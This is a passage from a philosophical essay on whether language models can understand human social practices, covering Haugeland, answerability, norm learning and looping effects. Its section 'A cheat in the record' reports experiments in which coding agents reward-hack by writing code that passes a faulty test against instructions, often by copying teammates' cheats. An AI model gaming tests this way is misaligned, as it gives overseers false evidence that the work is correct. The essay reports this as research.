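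The great majority of people in the past published nothing. Many households kept servants, and publishers printed advice on managing them, but far fewer servants published advice on managing an employer. Luo and colleagues narrow the selection further by relying heavily on one university's library. Underwood and colleagues looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay, Dublin and Peking. They still say that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test, which would be extremely hard to construct. Scanning more of the letters and diaries that survive will help, but not for groups who wrote none.

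Even prolific writers left out what their readers already knew. The etiquette manuals used to train talkie are a good source on manners, because they were written for people who were afraid of getting things wrong, but a poor source on rules that nobody broke. The researchers who studied ninety societies could catch models' errors about everyday norms because they had living respondents. A vintage model may make similar errors about 1900 that go undetected.

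Researchers can use texts to correct some mistakes. Underwood and colleagues could tell that the pious heroines were caricatures by comparing them with genuine dialogue, and developers could withhold a collection of diaries from training to test whether a model predicts their contents. Neither check replaces a participant who can hear an account of her own life and object to it. Historians lack such a participant too, so this limitation is not specific to machines. If a historian and a model make the same mistake about how servants talked among themselves, it will probably go uncorrected until someone finds a servant's diary.

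## Whether understanding requires taking part

Suppose somebody does find the servant's diary, and a model has correctly predicted every entry and can explain every joke. Some philosophers would still deny that the model understands the servants' way of life, because it never took part in that life or any other. They argue that the model doesn't care whether it gets the servants right, and that nobody can hold it accountable for what it says about them.

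### Giving a damn

The argument that understanding requires caring comes mainly from John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher whom Dreyfus inspired. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, retells a story from his 1979 essay on natural language. A dog frightened his friend's pet rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She very sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which can suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland, who said that computers don't give a damn, thought that a translator could choose the right word only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this takes a sense of oneself that can be awkwardly compromised.

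This now looks weak as a claim about translation, because the jeans and the applause show which kind of sheepishness the story is about, and a language model can use such clues as it uses "football" to interpret "duck". But Haugeland later developed an argument that doesn't depend on machines failing. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he asked how a thought or a sentence can be about anything. He answered that there must be a difference between getting a thing right and getting it wrong, and that this difference must depend on the thing itself. A scientific theory rules out some possible experimental results, so an experiment can conflict with it. But the conflict has no effect unless someone cares about it. An astronomer who noted that a planet was not where the theory predicted, and didn't care, would not be doing astronomy.

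Scientists usually resolve such a conflict by checking the instruments or reworking a calculation. Sometimes nothing works, and they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland regarded both responses as forms of responsibility, and he believed that human thought could not be about things in its own right without them. A printed page, by contrast, is about something only because people use it that way. *Haugeland's understanding* applies this to language models and rejects "additive" theories, which treat caring as an extra that a system could lack and still understand just as well.

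What would a system that didn't care do differently? The agent that repaired the shop's website found a conflict between the code and what it should do, and worked until the conflict was gone. Haugeland could reply that it did so only because somebody had given it that goal. He held that people can refuse a rule they are given, while a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. Still, caring ought to affect behavior. An astronomer who cares about the planet will keep checking even when a false result would earn the same salary, while one who cares only about the salary will stop. An examiner can test a machine in the same way by rewarding wrong answers as much as right ones, or more.

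### Being answerable

A woman who tells her neighbour the time of a funeral becomes answerable for what she says. If she says two, and he misses it because it was at one, he can ask how she got it wrong and blame her if she was guessing, and he may check next time. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that to be morally responsible for something, an agent must have helped to cause it, act on reasons and commitments, and be able to attribute its acts to itself. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with Fenoglio that a model commits itself to nothing. It adds that training on people's ratings only looks like an exchange of reasons, since reward and punishment would be meaningless to a model.

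That last point proves less than it seems to, because much of human upbringing is not an exchange of reasons either. A parent who says "We don't talk like that at funerals" often has no reason to add, and Wittgenstein's teacher soon ran out of reasons for writing 1002 after 1000. Models also do some of what answerable speakers do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* observes that they respond to inconsistencies by retracting or adjusting earlier claims, and argues that even among people this orderliness comes from conventional rules as well as deliberate intention. But a chatbot faces no social consequences for its mistakes. If it gives the wrong time for a funeral, it may apologise, but it loses no friends, and the next user doesn't know about the mistake.

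People could give a model standing. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could show a model to have standing, but leaves open whether future institutions might give it some. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They say that whether an AI system belongs to a political community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member, so the question is more about people than about the machine. But if recognition confers standing, then standing is unlikely to be part of understanding. If a parliament passed a law making an AI system liable for its advice and obliging it to give reasons on request, the system would gain standing, but its understanding of funerals would not change.

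### A historian, a dissenter and a former nun

Writers who say that understanding a practice requires taking part may mean that people must take part to learn it, that understanding it partly consists of taking part, or only that people must take part to be members. These claims need different evidence, and a few human cases help to distinguish them.

Manichaeism, a religion that spread from third-century Persia as far as China and later died out, forbade its holiest members to pick fruit because Manichaeans believed that picking it injured the divine light inside. Ordinary followers picked the fruit for them and were forgiven. A historian who has never taken part in the religion, and has no living Manichaean to correct her, can still explain why picking the fruit was both an offence and a good deed. If understanding a practice required taking part in it, she would not understand this one,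 which is hard to believe given that she can explain it.

A defender can point out that the historian has felt guilty, eaten with other people and done favours, and that she answers to fellow historians who demand her evidence. This is true, but it replaces the original claim with the weaker one that an interpreter must have taken part in some practice or other. It also suggests that her experience matters because of what she learned from it, which she might have learned some other way.

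Suppose a woman born in a village where widows wear black for life thinks the custom cruel and puts on a blue dress a month after her husband's funeral. She knows what the neighbours will say, who will say it first and which of them secretly agree with her. She understands the rule without accepting it, so understanding a custom does not require accepting it. But her case gives little support to the claim that outsiders can understand the custom too, because she learned it by growing up with it, and her neighbours blame her for breaking it as they would never blame a tourist.

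A nun who leaves her convent after thirty years is a better test of whether taking part is a component of understanding. She loses none of her understanding the day she leaves, as she would if taking part were a component of it. In ten years, though, her understanding will be out of date, as Collins's was about underground detectors. It is also common to be a member without understanding, since a baby can join a church by being baptised.

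These cases are evidence against the view that membership or current participation is part of understanding. They are consistent with the claim that people acquire understanding, and keep it current, by taking part. A machine may be able to learn much of a practice from text instead. Whether a machine that joins a group learns what a human newcomer would is a separate question.

### How a newcomer tells a rule from a habit

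To answer this question, a researcher has to say what separates a group's norms from everything else its members do. Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define a norm by how people react. A behaviour is normative if it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, which can range from a frown to prison. The pattern must hold among strangers, not just within one family. Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand in conversation, and people enforce these without being able to state them.

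*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the theory, says that people mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model does. Somebody at a funeral in effect answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", usually without deliberation, rather than working out which behaviour would bring the greatest benefit. Implicit norms are stored in long-term memory, like the numbers that training adjusts in a network, while explicit norms work like instructions in a prompt.

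If this is right, participants have no special way of following norms that a pattern-completing machine must lack. But the theory can't establish that by itself, because it assumes much of what is in dispute. Leibo and colleagues start from adults who already have their culture, represent each of them by a language model, and admit that they have less to say about how people acquire a culture. In the earlier paper, they also said they were not describing how people "really are" and asked readers to judge the model by its usefulness. The definition is more useful here, because it implies that a newcomer who wants to learn a group's norms must watch what the group punishes as well as what its members do.

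*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can work out a group's secret norm by taking part in its conversation. Two AI agents that knew the norm discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B. If the newcomer's message obeyed the norm, the agents shared their reasoning, which helped it to answer. If not, they replied only "No response." The researchers made up 48 norms that no model could know from its training, such as writing "brimble" for "because". The newcomer therefore had to infer the norm from what the agents wrote and when they withheld their reasoning.

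With only a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer mostly failed to follow the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote its messages. The researchers then added a second component that studied earlier debates and edited each message before the newcomer sent it. One version imitated the others' style, another first tried to state the rule, and a third compared messages that had received a reply with messages that got none. These versions helped a great deal, though results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model that did the editing.

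Next, the researchers gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, while members also habitually used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The editing component inferred that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a system followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. Versions designed to take account of the group's silences copied somewhat fewer.

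Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside. A guest at an unfamiliar dinner who imitates the host's every gesture will look odd but probably won't offend anyone, and young children also copy an adult's pointless actions, apparently because they take them for rules. But children copy less when the pointless action has a downside. So Wynn and her team limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave members quirks that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The systems kept copying even though they were told about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

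Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot tell which behaviour a group enforces. The test with costly quirks supports this for the systems they built. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the newcomer was a tiny model, the best editing model was not large either, and no people were tested on the same task. The newcomer also could not plan an experiment. A person who suspected that the triangle was optional would leave it out once and see whether the others still answered. Wynn and colleagues leave for later work a system that decides when to watch and when to join in. The ability to make that choice is much of what a human newcomer gains by taking part.

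### A cheat in the record

The newcomer to that group had to interpret silence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which agents could read a verdict in plain words. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could be honest and fail, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test. This is close to the examination that Haugeland's argument requires, because the wrong answer is rewarded more than the right one.

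When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted, with each program labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then changed the label but kept the cheat the same. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats, 59 still cheated.

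Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, by showing what the group tolerates, or the cheat may simply supply a method, by showing code that works. The label's effect on copying favours permission, as does the drop in copying from 96% to 68% when a single line was added to state that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The copying of rejected cheats favours method. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves and see that the code passed, regardless of the label.

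Some evidence suggests that the permission did not come from a group. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. The lone agents had no group norm to follow, so they were probably responding to the information about what the checker would accept. A note admitting that the test was faulty had the opposite effect, roughly halving copying in two of the three models for which Vaid reports it.

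Approval changed what the agents did, so they were not merely imitating. But much of the approval that influenced them came from an automatic checker, and their copying often continued despite disapproval. Drivers who speed because everybody does, and because the police let it pass, are arguably following the local norm. About a third of the agents in the reviewer experiment acted more like a driver who sees the car in front get fined and then speeds up to match it, which is not following the norm. Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily after seeing signs that others have.

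When the record carried no labels, an honest teammate's warning in the group chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after such a warning. The habit partly persisted after agents left the group. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat and moved on to a new problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

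One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, as someone who cared whether the program was right would do. Haugeland could still deny that it cared, but he could no longer cite its conduct as evidence. The result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a rival did. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming.

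### Whether deployed models are still outside

Both sets of experiments put models into artificial groups of other models. Outside the laboratory, more than a billion people use AI, and many of them tell it when it is wrong. This suggests that AI is not simply an outsider to human practices, just as an ethnographer who talked to that many people and took their corrections would hardly be one.

Within a conversation, models adapt to people almost too readily. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and measured how much more likely than usual a speaker is to use a word, or a type of word, when the other party has just used it. For common nouns in English, users scored 0.14, close to the 0.10 to 0.13 for people talking to each other, while ChatGPT scored 0.44, about three times as high. These scores don't show whether ChatGPT accepts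 corrections. The conversations date from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may differ.

Correction among people is also public, since others can watch how a challenged speaker responds. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, looked for such responses on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, and in five similar Reddit communities from before chatbots were common. Challenged authors returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. Moltbook was only weeks old, but the gap remained when the researchers limited the Reddit data to each community's first six months.

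The few agents that returned often gave a proper answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the platform's design more than the agents' ability. A further test supported them by showing that a notification was not enough and that an agent had to see the criticism itself. This fits the view that being answerable depends on arrangements among speakers. A forum that showed the agent every challenge and kept a public record of its replies would make the agent more answerable than Moltbook does, and perhaps more than some human forums would.

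Most lasting corrections go through companies, which collect users' ratings and complaints and train the next version on some of them. Leibo and his colleagues imagine a community adjusting its own chatbot instead, with members rebuking it, or rebuking one another where it could observe them. Such a chatbot would learn the group's norms much as a newcomer does. It would also need to distinguish what the group rebukes from what its members merely do, which Wynn's systems could not.

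### Descriptions that people read

A deployed model also differs from the historian of Manichaeism in that the people it represents can read what it writes. In the 1970s, the sociologist Anthony Giddens called this feature of social science the "double hermeneutic". Sociologists interpret people who have already interpreted their own lives, and those people may then adopt the sociologists' concepts. Giddens later gave the example of marriage. Couples know roughly how many marriages end in divorce, partly because researchers have counted, and this knowledge affects whether and how they marry.

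The philosopher Ian Hacking studied what happens when a description labels a kind of person. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises his idea of "looping effects", in which classifying people changes them and the changed people then alter the classification. Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. When the diagnosis revived around 1970, patients typically had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned from doctors, books and television what the condition was like, and doctors revised their account of it to fit the new patients. The doctors therefore helped shape the condition they were describing, although they did not have it themselves.

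Language models could start loops of this kind, since people read what models write and later models learn from what those people write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) says that models "have joined the community that maintains the human codebook". *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that models change which expressions people meet but human speakers still select the ones that survive. Liapis and Panagopoulos likewise hold that the machine has no authority of its own and that its phrasings matter only once people and institutions keep using them.

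The best evidence is about single words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes, keeping only unscripted talk because speakers can't paste a chatbot's sentences into it. For each word that ChatGPT favours, it estimated how common the word would have become without ChatGPT, using a weighted mixture of other words that had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13.

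An experiment with 496 people makes it more plausible that the chatbot was the cause. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that, for example, said either "mug" or "cup". A few minutes later, with the partner gone, they described new pictures aloud. They used the AI's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Because the delay was so short, the result is little evidence about the effects of years of use. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also examined unscripted speech, found only a moderate and selective shift and no significant rise in the use of "delve". It also warned that models may be amplifying words that were already spreading.

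By late 2024 the use of "delve" was declining, and in the science podcasts it ended up 15% below the estimate. The decline began as people were learning that the word was a mark of AI writing. OpenAI also released a new model at about that time, so Yakura and colleagues cannot say which caused the decline. If speakers dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot, this is a small example of what Hacking described, in which people change their behaviour after learning how others classify them.

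There is less evidence about judgement. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a debate. The model affected both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. They also cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Both studies observed people during or just after their use of a model, and neither shows that a community's standards have changed.

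Even if such influence does not make a model a participant, it complicates any test of how well the model represents a practice. Eriksson and colleagues found that models make societies look more alike than they are. If people in many countries write with such models and adopt some of their habits, the societies may become more alike, and the models' estimates would become more accurate even though the models had learned nothing new. To detect this, researchers would need surveys from before the models came into wide use, and would have to check whether heavy users have changed more than neighbours who use the models less.
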